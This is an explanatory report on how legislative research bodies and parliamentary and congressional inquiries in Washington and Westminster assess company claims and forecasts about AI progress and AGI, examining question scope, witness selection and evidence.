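# How Legislative Research Services and Parliamentary Inquiries Judge Claims About AI Progress

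## Who advises legislatures on AI, and the claims they must judge

Legislative research services are offices inside a congress or parliament that supply its members with information and analysis. Parliamentary inquiries are investigations in which a committee of members gathers evidence, questions witnesses and publishes a report. Both now have to advise lawmakers on claims that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon match or surpass people at mental work. Many of those claims come from the companies that build the systems, and few members have the time or the training to check them on their own.

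Claims about AI progress often use the same few terms. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define, but roughly means AI that matches people across most or all mental tasks. People disagree about which tasks count and how skilled the people in the comparison should be, so two witnesses can give very different dates for AGI even if they expect AI to progress in much the same way.

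### The bodies in Washington

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is a department of the Library of Congress. It began in 1914 as a reference unit that mostly passed on facts and other people's research, and in 1970 Congress renamed it and told it to do more analysis of its own. Only members of Congress and their staff can place requests, but CRS can also prepare material on its own initiative when it expects a request. The U.S. Code requires it to serve Congress "without partisan bias". CRS makes no policy recommendations, and its analysts supply information to help members make their own decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2011).

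The Congressional Research Service (CRS) publishes a lot on AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of selected CRS products, has twelve headings, including biology, elections and data centres, and covers long reports, short papers, legal notes and videos. No title on the list mentions AGI or a forecast of AI progress, so a member of Congress who wants to judge such a forecast must look in a paper on another subject or ask an analyst. The public sees only part of what analysts tell members. A 2018 law covers public access to CRS reports, but analysts also write memoranda and give briefings for individual clients, and they work under a duty of confidentiality.

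The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. Under its 2017 protocols, it gives first priority to mandates in laws or committee reports, then to requests from the leaders of Congress and its committees, then to requests from individual members. It also keeps a limited share of its resources for work started by its head, the Comptroller General. GAO's audits of federal programmes include recommendations, while its technology assessments, which explain how a technology works and how it may affect society, usually offer "policy options" instead. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) describes a 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine that listed 11 options, with points to consider about each.

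GAO modelled its technology assessments on those of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that no longer exists. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. Nine years later Congress created OTA to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set OTA's policies, and committee chairs could ask it for studies. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. According to the agency's own *The OTA Legacy*, OTA staff regarded their work as deeper and more technical than that of GAO, which mainly evaluated existing programmes, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which supplied rapid information. The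 fullest recent history of OTA is CRS's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after Congress ended its funding during a wider effort to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who led the argument for closing it in the House, praised OTA's staff but said that CRS and GAO could do the same job. Critics had also complained for years that studies arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform. Participants in a 2018 workshop recalled that a report could take 18 months or more.

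The charge of bias is the most relevant one for AI, because the most bitter dispute over it concerned a claim about what a technology would be able to do. In the 1980s OTA published a study that cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff in 1984 of putting the political aim of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis, and Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking them over it in 1988. OTA's director had asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a former representative, said in 2016 that OTA had seen that the technology would not work as claimed and had said so. The Congressional Research Service judged that criticisms like these,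 together with the complaints about delay and duplication, probably helped lead to OTA's closure. An adviser can therefore lose the support of members who believed a capability claim, even if its doubts about the claim were right or at least defensible.

GAO took on OTA's work slowly. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial, and GAO used it to assess biometric technology for border control, with advice from 35 outside experts at two meetings. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments. OTA's 750 documents included workshop proceedings and short memoranda, but its output was still larger than GAO's. The gap has narrowed since 2019, when GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team. GAO expected that team to grow from 49 people to 175 by 2025, and counted 32 technology assessments since 2019, including two 2024 reports on generative AI (systems that produce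 text, images or other content). It often starts these assessments itself, to anticipate what several committees will want.

The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force. The House voted in 2019 to provide $6 million to bring the office back, but the final budget included no money for it.

### The bodies in Westminster

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords, especially their select committees. It publishes peer-reviewed briefings on subjects where the research is new or especially complex, and a board that meets quarterly advises it, according to POST's *What we do*. The authors and the Head of POST choose the topics and content of briefings, and only sometimes consult the board and parliamentary colleagues. POST's *Editorial policy* also states that authors often interview people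 in industry, as well as academics, officials and charities, and that POST does not normally update a briefing after publication.

The House of Commons Library works for members of Parliament (MPs) of all parties and aims to brief them on every major government bill before its first full debate. Its authors and Director of Research decide the content, and they revise their papers often, which is the main practical difference from POST, according to the House of Commons Library's *Editorial policy*. The House of Lords Library does similar work for the upper chamber, publishing a briefing on every major item of business and answering thousands of enquiries a year, according to its *Research Briefings*. POST and the two libraries inform members but do not make recommendations.

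Select committees are cross-party groups of members that hold inquiries and publish reports with recommendations. The Commons has one for each government department, with up to 11 members. Members choose what to investigate, collect written submissions and question witnesses in person. The government usually has 60 days to reply to a report, according to UK Parliament. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that ministers and others on the government payroll cannot sit on these committees, and that inquiries have no formal template. The Lords also has committees, one of which published a report on large language models in February 2024 after taking evidence from AI companies and their critics.

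When a select committee accepts or rejects a company's claim, politicians are making that judgement, and they can then recommend what the government should do about it. A CRS analyst or a POST author has a duty of impartiality and does not make such recommendations. The two kinds of document can therefore present the same claim quite differently, even when they draw on the same evidence.

### Three kinds of claim

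Company statements about AI progress mix three sorts of assertion that need different evidence.

Some claims are about what AI systems can do now. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stated that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, meaning code accepted into its working software. An auditor could in principle check this, but would need Anthropic's records and a rule for what to count. The percentage does not distinguish between code that a model typed after detailed instructions from an engineer and code that it planned and tested by itself. It also describes one company whose staff are unusually good at using its own product. A lawmaker would need several further assumptions to conclude from it that software engineers elsewhere are about to lose their jobs.

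Other claims are capability forecasts, which say that AI will be able to do a given thing by a given date. Anthropic made one in the same publication, where it wrote that if the current trend holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. Nobody can test this in 2026, but an adviser can examine the reasoning. Because the forecast extrapolates a trend, the adviser can ask how long the trend has run, whether the tests behind it still work for the newest models, and what might change its course. Anthropic also qualified the forecast with "if the trend holds" and "could", so 2027 could pass without such systems and Anthropic would not have been wrong. Someone who wanted to check the forecast later would have to specify which tasks it covers and how often the system must succeed at them.

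In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave March 2028 as its goal for an automated AI researcher. The date resembles a forecast but is a target, so it is evidence of what the company intends and is spending money on. It is weaker evidence of what will happen, because companies miss targets and this one also depends on what OpenAI will accept as an automated researcher. In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", by its own measurements. An adviser who reports the 2028 date to members should probably tell them that the company sets the goal, defines it and judges whether it has been met.

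Claims about harm depend on people as well as machines. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which reports its safety findings on those models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. To estimate the harm, a committee would have to ask how many such actors exist, whether they could obtain the model with its safeguards off, and what else might prevent an attack. An AI laboratory knows a good deal about its model but has no special knowledge of these other matters, so police forces, intelligence agencies and public health officials may be better witnesses on them.

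Advisers can lose track of these differences because a witness may make all three kinds of claim in one answer. Strong evidence of present coding ability gives some support to a forecast about 2027, though people dispute how much. It gives hardly any support to a particular figure for deaths or lost jobs.

### Why the claims are hard to check

Legislatures rarely test AI models themselves. Even OTA, the most technical body Congress has had, could not have done so, because the law that created it barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities. Today's services mostly read published work, interview people and convene experts. GAO has an Innovation Lab whose 15 staff bring hands-on knowledge to its AI reports, but the products it highlights are AI tools for GAO's own use and a framework for holding federal agencies to account, not independent tests of frontier models.

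AI companies hold the best data. GAO staff interviewed several leading firms for *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an assessment of how developers build and release generative AI. None of the firms disclosed details of their training data beyond the high-level descriptions they had already published. The assessment's account of safety practices also depends on information from the companies, because developers run benchmark tests on their own models and do their own red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Outsiders can repeat some benchmark tests once a model is on sale, but forecasts usually concern models that are still inside the company, where outsiders cannot test them.

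The research services also have little power to demand information from AI companies. CRS can require records from federal departments when a committee authorises it, and GAO has broad rights of access to information held by federal agencies. Both sets of powers grew out of Congress's rivalry with the executive branch and are poorly suited to private AI companies. OTA's board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which might have been useful here. Senator Bartlett's scientists also needed Congress to approve their money, whereas AI developers raise most of theirs from investors and customers, so a company has less to lose by saying little.

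AI companies also have a stake in how their claims are judged, and their interests can conflict. A firm that is raising money gains if investors believe that its systems will soon do the work of skilled staff. Before lawmakers, the same firm may want the dangers to look manageable, so that new rules stay light, or grave, so that only large firms can afford to comply. The second possibility is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's admission about Mythos 5 shows how hard motives are to read. It is unwelcome news about the company's own product, which normally makes a statement more believable, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. Discounting everything a company says would still be a mistake, because its staff may be the only people who have used the newest model.

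The speed of AI development makes these problems worse. GAO observed in 2024 that the industry releases new models several times a year, so by the time a study on OTA's old 18-month timetable came out, several newer models would have replaced the systems it described. Congress also has fewer staff to absorb the advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2019 study that Congress requested from the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. These staff would have to read a technology assessment, notice that a 2028 target is not a prediction, and warn a member before the hearing.

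## Setting the question: definition, scope and time limit

An inquiry's question determines which claims it has to judge. A committee that asks about one kind of system over the next three years does not have to judge a company's claim about another kind of system, or about the year 2030. Two bodies that reported to legislators in 2024 framed their work very differently. A House of Lords committee limited its study of large language models to the next three years and left AGI undefined. A commission that advises the US Congress recommended a national programme to build AGI, defined it in one sentence and gave no date.

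### Three years of large language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee explained the scope of its inquiry in the first three paragraphs of *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It wanted to examine how LLMs were likely to develop over the next three years and what the UK would have to do to respond in time. It chose LLMs as a "comparatively contained case study" of generative AI, and wanted to concentrate on what was new about the technology because earlier parliamentary reports had already covered AI in general.

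The narrow scope let the committee ask questions that people could answer. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the cost of developing a leading model could rise to between $600 million and $3 billion over the next three years. It also expected developers to run out of high-quality public text in that time. Both forecasts use the committee's time frame, so anyone can check them later.

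The time limit also made some of the committee's own forecasts more exact. It thought that open models, which outsiders can download and adapt, were unlikely to outclass the best closed ones within three years "if judged on a suite of benchmarks". That forecast compares two known groups and has a test and a deadline. The committee also saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps in solving real-world problems, but it had no test for "game-changing", so it is hard to see how that forecast could be proved wrong.

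The committee's focus on LLMs had drawbacks. Its list of ten key terms omits AGI. The nearest term, "frontier AI", compares a model with the best existing models, not with people, so the committee's vocabulary could not express the claim that AI will match people at most work. Its definition of an LLM also covers only written text, so later systems that work on a computer for days or control a robot fall partly or wholly outside the inquiry. The committee did look beyond this definition to models linked to other software, models that move things in the physical world, and AI that helps to build AI. However, it gave the last two only a few sentences each, although many forecasts of human-level AI depend on AI speeding up its own development.

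Ian Hogarth, who then chaired the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, told the committee that the compute used for new models could grow by up to a millionfold in the next decade and yield "breath-taking capabilities". The committee quoted him in its account of trends, but its time limit restricted its question to the first three of those ten years. If compute grew a millionfold at a steady rate over the decade, it would grow about 60-fold in the first three years, so nearly all of the increase would come after the committee's period had ended.

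The shorter period has a reasonable defence. The committee noted that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade. A committee that had asked a ten-year question at the start of that decade would probably have failed to foresee this. But a three-year question at the same date would, at a steady rate of growth, have covered only a 200-fold rise, and members would have had little warning of the rest. A committee could ask for a detailed judgement over three years and a much rougher one over ten, as long as it made clear which was which.

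The start of the three years is also slightly unclear. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023, and the call for evidence closed that September, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The report came out on 2 February 2024, so "the next three years" could end in July 2026 or February 2027. Someone who read the report when it appeared would more naturally assume the later date, but witnesses were working from the earlier one when they wrote their evidence. A system that arrived in March 2028, OpenAI's current target for an automated AI researcher, would come at least 13 months after the inquiry's three-year period ended.

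In its summary, the committee judged catastrophic risks unlikely within three years, but it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" without giving a time limit. Someone who expects the danger to come in the 2030s could accept everything the committee found about the years to 2027 and still disagree that the wider concerns are exaggerated.

### A race to AGI with no date

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. Its 12 members unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which contains 32 recommendations. The first of the ten that members considered most important is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The programme would give leading AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts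 and funding. The secretary of defense would also give items needed for AI development a "DX rating", which puts orders for them at the front of suppliers' queues.

Under the Commission's definition, an AGI must equal or exceed human abilities in every kind of mental work and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI system that matched skilled people at everything would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because it would not surpass the best mathematician at mathematics or the best novelist at writing novels. A programme manager could not tell from this definition when the programme had succeeded.

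Journalists then reported the goal in several different ways. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted the Commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the word in the published text is "surpass". *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) kept only the first half of the definition. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created. That goal compares American systems with Chinese ones rather than with people, so American companies could meet it without building AGI.

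The evidence for the recommendation should be in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the annual report chapter that contains it. The chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing, consultations with experts and published research. Its long section on AI compares the two countries' chips, compute, models, data, researchers and military uses. The section gives no date for AGI or estimate of its likelihood, and cites no witness who argues that anyone can build it. One AI witness at the hearing, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, said the testimony covered Chinese investment, the institutions behind it, Chinese AI governance and the effect of American limits on investment. That testimony could support a judgement about China's AI industry, but it was not about AGI.

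In the same chapter, the Commission treated other technologies with more care. It noted that experts disagree about the timing of quantum technology, and it gave dated, attributed forecasts. The Defense Science Board expected quantum sensors to become useful in operations between 2024 and 2029, while Edward Parker of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, thought the most important uses of quantum computers, such as breaking codes, were unlikely before 2030. The Commission also wrote that it was unclear when humanoid robots would be widely available. It was wary of claims by companies too, at least Chinese ones. When a Huawei executive claimed that the firm's AI chip reached up to 80% of the performance of an Nvidia chip in training language models, the Commission compared the claim with press reports and a CSET analysis that found a smaller improvement than the company had advertised.

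The difference probably arises because the Commission asked how mature quantum technology was, but for AI it mostly asked which country was ahead. A country can be ahead even if AGI is decades away or impossible. The case for a crash programme needs at least four premises: that AGI is possible, that it could arrive soon enough for funding now to matter, that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, and that China might otherwise get there first. The chapter has a lot of material on the fourth, though some of it makes the race look less urgent, such as the view of Alibaba's chairman that Chinese firms were at least two years behind. It supports the third with a general argument about leads in key technologies, and it assumes the first two.

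Critics made this point at once. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the online newsletter Obsolete, called the evidence for the race "threadbare". It noted that AGI appears in the report only where the Commission recommends racing to build it, although Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The article compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. It also listed technical mistakes. The chapter does refer to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and to OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model".

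The mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the final text, but they have little bearing on whether AGI is possible. The missing evidence is a more serious objection, and the Commission has two partial answers. First, it receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex, so members of Congress may have seen more evidence than the public has. Second, it could argue that AGI would matter so much that even a small chance of China building it first justifies a large programme. That argument is respectable, but it needs rough estimates of the probability and cost, and it must account for the risk that an American crash programme would provoke a Chinese one.

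The dispute about China's intentions is also partly about a definition. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the Commission, Luong (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and compared it with the Chinese term, which translators give as either "general artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Luong explained that Chinese documents use the term for AI with broad abilities and do not equate those abilities with human intelligence. The Chinese goals for it are ones such as higher manufacturing productivity. An American who reads a translated plan for "AGI" could therefore think it is a plan for superhuman machines when it is a plan for useful industrial software. Luong also found that Chinese developers had greatly narrowed the gap with American ones in 2025, so the competition is real even if the two sides have different goals.

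The Commission cited no company executive in support of AGI, so it is hard to say how much weight it gave to company claims. Its recommendation would still send public money to the companies making those claims. Helberg, who co-chaired the 2024 hearing, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI products to the US government. His role is a reason to want the evidence in writing, though it does not show that Palantir influenced the recommendation, which all 12 members endorsed. Commissioners kept discussing the proposal in public, including in an interview with Axios (2025) three months later.

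### One forecast under three questions

Anthropic's conditional forecast that AI systems in 2027 will be able to do tasks that take a person weeks is a useful test case. Suppose a committee considered it in October 2026.

With a three-year question, the committee's period would run to October 2029 and include all of 2027. Members could ask Anthropic to set the tasks and success rate in advance, then call the company back when the period ended. They would not have to accept its predicted date, because a system that arrived two years late would still fall within the period. The start date matters, though, because the Lords' period ended in February 2027 at the latest. A committee using that period could correctly report that such systems were unlikely within it, and Anthropic could still turn out to be right that summer.

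A ten-year question would run to 2036. An error of a few years in the company's date would hardly matter, but members would have to think about what came after week-long tasks, where the trend is much less help. If, purely for illustration, the length of task that AI could handle doubled every year from two weeks in 2027, it would reach 1,024 weeks by 2036, or nearly 20 years of one person's work. Few people would trust that number, and Anthropic's staff have no special ability to say when the trend would change. The committee would need to hear from people who study chip supply, energy and the history of other technologies, and to accept a much vaguer answer.

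Without a date, the question becomes whether AI could ever do tasks that take a person weeks. Someone who expects this in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 would both answer yes, so their answers would not show the disagreement that legislators most need to know about. The Commission's AGI recommendation has this problem. Rinko reported in December 2024 that some experts, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of the AI company xAI, thought the first AGI could arrive in 2025. The Commission could have examined that forecast, and 2025 ended without a system that met the Commission's definition of AGI. But the Commission had adopted no date, so the failed forecast did not count against its recommendation. Altman and Musk may also have had a definition in mind that was easier to meet.

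### Signs of a badly set question

Committee staff can catch some of these faults before the first hearing. If two staff members separately apply the inquiry's definition to the best current system and disagree about whether it qualifies, witnesses will disagree in the same way, and the committee may mistake this for a dispute about the future. Staff can also list the assumptions behind a likely recommendation and look for a witness on each one. In the Commission's case, the list would have had no witness for the first two premises.

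A question can also presuppose its answer. "How can we win the race?" leaves no room for a witness who doubts that there is a race. An inquiry can leave that open by asking, "What would show that a rival is trying to build this, and have we seen it?"

The time limit should reflect how long a response takes. The Lords committee noted that seatbelts date from 1885 but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. New laws rarely take that long, but if a committee looks three years ahead, waits months for the government's reply and then waits for legislation, the period may end before any rule takes effect.

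## Choosing witnesses and gathering evidence

UK select committees usually start with an open call for written answers to published questions, then decide whom to question in person. US congressional committees mostly invite their witnesses. The chair picks a few, the minority party usually adds one, and the panel testifies and takes questions in a single sitting. An open call tends to draw people who have a grievance or the time to write, while an invited panel often reflects what the chair already thinks.

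### The open call in the House of Lords

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked six main questions in its call for evidence on LLMs. The first was how the models would develop over the next three years, and a follow-up was what could raise confidence in such forecasts. As background, the call cited estimates by the bank Goldman Sachs that generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over ten years and expose 300 million jobs to automation. People tend to answer a question in the terms in which it is asked, so citing these estimates gave one bank's forecast an advantage before any evidence arrived.

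The replies to the call for evidence came to over 900 pages, with reference numbers running up to 120. Number 2 was from Epoch, the research group whose cost forecasts the committee later quoted. A chair who invited only a few witnesses would probably have missed it. The call also drew many copyright holders, including Getty Images, the Guardian Media Group and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain. They were good witnesses for the committee's chapter on copyright, but they had no special knowledge of what models would be able to do in 2026.

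The committee's specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, mainly gave technical advice. He was also a research director at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, which supplied two of the oral witnesses and a written submission. He sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, a company that also sent a submission. Wooldridge agreed with the Turing Institute not to disclose information about the inquiry and to avoid policy work on the inquiry's core topics until it ended. The committee published his ties to both organisations. The field is so small that any adviser who understood the subject would probably have had similar ties.

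On 12 December 2023, nine of the 13 members also visited Google, where the company's health team gave talks, demonstrated LLM tools and answered questions on subjects that included future trends. They went on to University College London the same day, and a week earlier they had met small businesses at the offices of Intuit, a software company. The committee published a short summary of the Google visit, whereas it numbered and published the questions it asked in formal sessions. A demonstration can teach members a lot about what a tool does well, but it is a poor way to find out how often the tool fails because the host chooses the tasks.

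### The 41 oral witnesses

The committee took oral evidence from 41 people, whom it listed with their job titles. Sorted by main job, they divide like this:

| Background | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 16 |
| Government and regulators | 9 |
| Universities | 8 |
| Research institutes, think tanks and an innovation agency | 5 |
| Trade associations | 2 |
| Law firm | 1 |

A few of these classifications are arguable. John McDermid, for example, is a professor at York and also chairs a software company. If he, the lawyer and the two trade association witnesses count as business, the business total rises from 16 to 20, or from 39% to 49%.

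The 16 included people from the telecoms company BT, a security firm and the publisher RELX. About seven worked for companies that were developing their own large models: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Cohere, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha. Officials and regulators outnumbered them.

None of the American technology giants sent its chief executive. Google DeepMind sent Zoubin Ghahramani, its vice-president of research, IBM sent its UK director of research, and the Canadian developer Cohere sent its chief scientist. Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI sent policy staff. The only chief executive from a model developer was Jonas Andrulis of the German company Aleph Alpha. OpenAI gave only written evidence, although the call for evidence had singled out its GPT-3 and GPT-4 models as notable advances. Members therefore could not question the company in person about its promise of "immense,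 tangible benefits to society". Anthropic is not on the list of witnesses. The committee did not record whether it had invited OpenAI or Anthropic to appear.

The order and grouping of witnesses gave the committee some chances to test what companies told it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, sat on the same panel as Cohere's chief scientist. Microsoft and Meta sat together without a critic and answered ten questions. Regulators came next, followed by the government's chief scientific adviser and the AI minister, so members could put the companies' claims to officials. The chief scientific adviser answered 18 questions alone, while Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha answered 17 between them.

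### Invited panels in Congress

A House hearing on the future of AI on 17 September 2025 followed the normal American procedure. According to the official record, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), three witnesses sent written statements in advance, swore an oath and had five minutes each to speak before members questioned them. Six members attended, and the record lists one of the witnesses as the minority's.

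Outsiders can still get material into the record of an American hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), the record of an earlier hearing, runs past page 1,480 and includes letters from an engineers' association, a consumer group, Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Members can also add documents. At the 2025 hearing, the only article a member submitted was by Google, about its own coding system, AlphaEvolve.

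That earlier hearing, on 16 May 2023, was the first of six that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight. Its three witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes all six hearings and includes much of what the witnesses claimed. Altman told senators that OpenAI was building tools that could "one day" help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer, but he gave no date and admitted that its current systems could not do this. He also presented the company as choosing between releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, and building something very powerful in secret. Leach objected that this left out the possibility of not building it.

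The witnesses challenged one another over how to regulate AI. PBS reported that Montgomery asked for narrow rules on particular uses of AI and opposed proposals by Altman and Marcus for an AI regulator. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists elections and company liability among his main concerns that day. These were sensible topics, but discussing them did not require anyone to explain how fast AI would improve, or how they knew.

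The second hearing, in July 2023, shows that academic witnesses are not always cautious. Russell told senators that AGI could have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion, more than 200 times the value of the US stock market. He did not explain the estimate at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said at the same hearing that superhuman AI was perhaps "a couple of years away".

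### The closed forums of 2023

That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, decided that ordinary hearings were too slow and held nine private "AI Insight Forums" instead. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests between September and December. More than 65 senators attended the first forum but could not ask questions, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. The 22 guests at that forum included Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained beforehand that companies would be able to lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported. She was exaggerating a little, since the guests also included a union leader and an expert on auditing algorithms, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight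 Forum*. *Taking Stock* also argued that prepared remarks by chief executives were of limited use if senators could not ask follow-up questions.

The eighth forum dealt most directly with the future of AI, and only six senators, including the four hosts, attended any of it. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", meaning their probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from AGI. According to Miller, many guests thought AGI would come very soon. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a double-digit probability of doom but did not think an exact figure was useful. Hodan Omaar, of a technology policy think tank, considered the risk comparable to other hypothetical and unproven ones. Russell rejected the question, arguing that the outcome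 depends on what people decide to do.

Russell also noticed that several guests had put the risk at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Outsiders cannot check this because nobody published the spoken answers. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists written statements from 15 of the 17 guests, but for the spoken answers outsiders have only what participants chose to tell reporters. Even if the pattern is real, the guests' beliefs could explain their investments, since people who think AI will kill everyone are less likely to invest in it. Thirty seconds was also too short for anyone to give reasons, and without reasons a senator would have had little basis for preferring one number to another.

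Some guests at the forums did dispute company claims. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told the fourth forum that some AI products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, do not seem to work for anyone. At the ninth, on national security, technology firms asked the government to make "big bets" on AI. Matthew Biggs, a union president, replied that this meant spending billions of dollars of taxpayers' money on something nobody was sure about. He was the only union representative among the 21 guests.

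### Insiders, and the hearings since

On 17 September 2024 the Senate subcommittee instead invited people who had left or criticised the industry. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that the leading companies treated AGI as an entirely serious goal and that the public did not realise this. William Saunders, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, said the company was raising billions of dollars to build AGI. According to an opinion article in TIME, he thought it might be as little as three years away. Hawley said these witnesses lacked the executives' vested interest in painting a rosy picture.

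Hawley had a point, but it applies better to some of the testimony than to the rest. Toner and Saunders had seen what people inside OpenAI believed and planned, so they were strong witnesses on whether AGI was a real goal or a marketing slogan. Their time at the company gave them a less obvious advantage in forecasting whether it would arrive by 2027. They could also share mistakes with former colleagues, having formed their views in the same offices. None of the four witnesses represented a leading AI developer, so no developer had to answer Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI employees could at times have stolen the company's most advanced models. Blumenthal told the hearing that the latest prediction for AGI was "one to three years". Fourteen months earlier it had been "a couple of years", so the expected date had moved back by roughly as much time as had passed.

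Companies have also cited the speed of AI to argue for lighter rules. Altman had backed a regulator in 2023, but in 2025 he returned to Congress and asked for a single "light touch" federal framework, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. He said it would let companies move at the speed the moment required. That May, a House subcommittee heard evidence on AI regulation from witnesses including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the free-market R Street Institute, and the Democrats had one witness. R Street carried a report headed *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation*.

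Members asked much more about AGI at a House hearing on China in June 2025, where the opening statement described AI as the century's "defining strategic asset" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The AI policy newsletter Transformer quoted their questions with approval in *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Representative Jill Tokuda asked Mark Beall, a witness who had warned about superintelligence, whether China or Russia might lose control of such a system. Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of AI automating AI research. These questions were informed, but they were about the consequences of superintelligence, and none of those in the newsletter asked a witness for reasons to expect it soon.

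The fullest statement about pace came at the September 2025 hearing, from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. He cited METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Hammond told members that GPT-5 could do tasks that took engineers two hours and 17 minutes, and that this length doubled every four to seven months, so two more doublings would bring AI agents to a full working day in eight to 14 months. The arithmetic was right, since two doublings give just over nine hours. But METR's figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and Hammond left that out of his opening statement. Members could easily have concluded that GPT-5 did two-hour tasks reliably.

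Hammond's forecast did well. Within eight months of the hearing, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The forecast probably worked because Hammond extended a measured trend by a short distance and stated his assumptions. He also thought it plausible that the first "superintelligent AI scientists" would arrive by the end of 2025, but he gave no test for that claim, and it is hard to say whether it came true.

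Hammond also told members that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had recently testified that he expected transformative AI as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027. Because members heard this forecast secondhand, they could not ask Clark what he meant by "transformative" or what he had seen that led him to expect it so soon. As of October 2026, the date he gave had not passed.

The other two witnesses had different subjects. Kinsey Fabrizio, who represented a trade association of more than 1,200 technology companies, wanted a ten-year pause on the enforcement of state AI laws. She complained that the public debate focused too much on how AI might evolve. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the minority's witness, began by saying that AI was already here. The panel was balanced between the parties but included no one who expected progress to slow. The chair, Nancy Mace, told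 members that some experts thought AGI was a few years away and others thought it decades away or impossible, but no one from the second group had been invited to explain their view.

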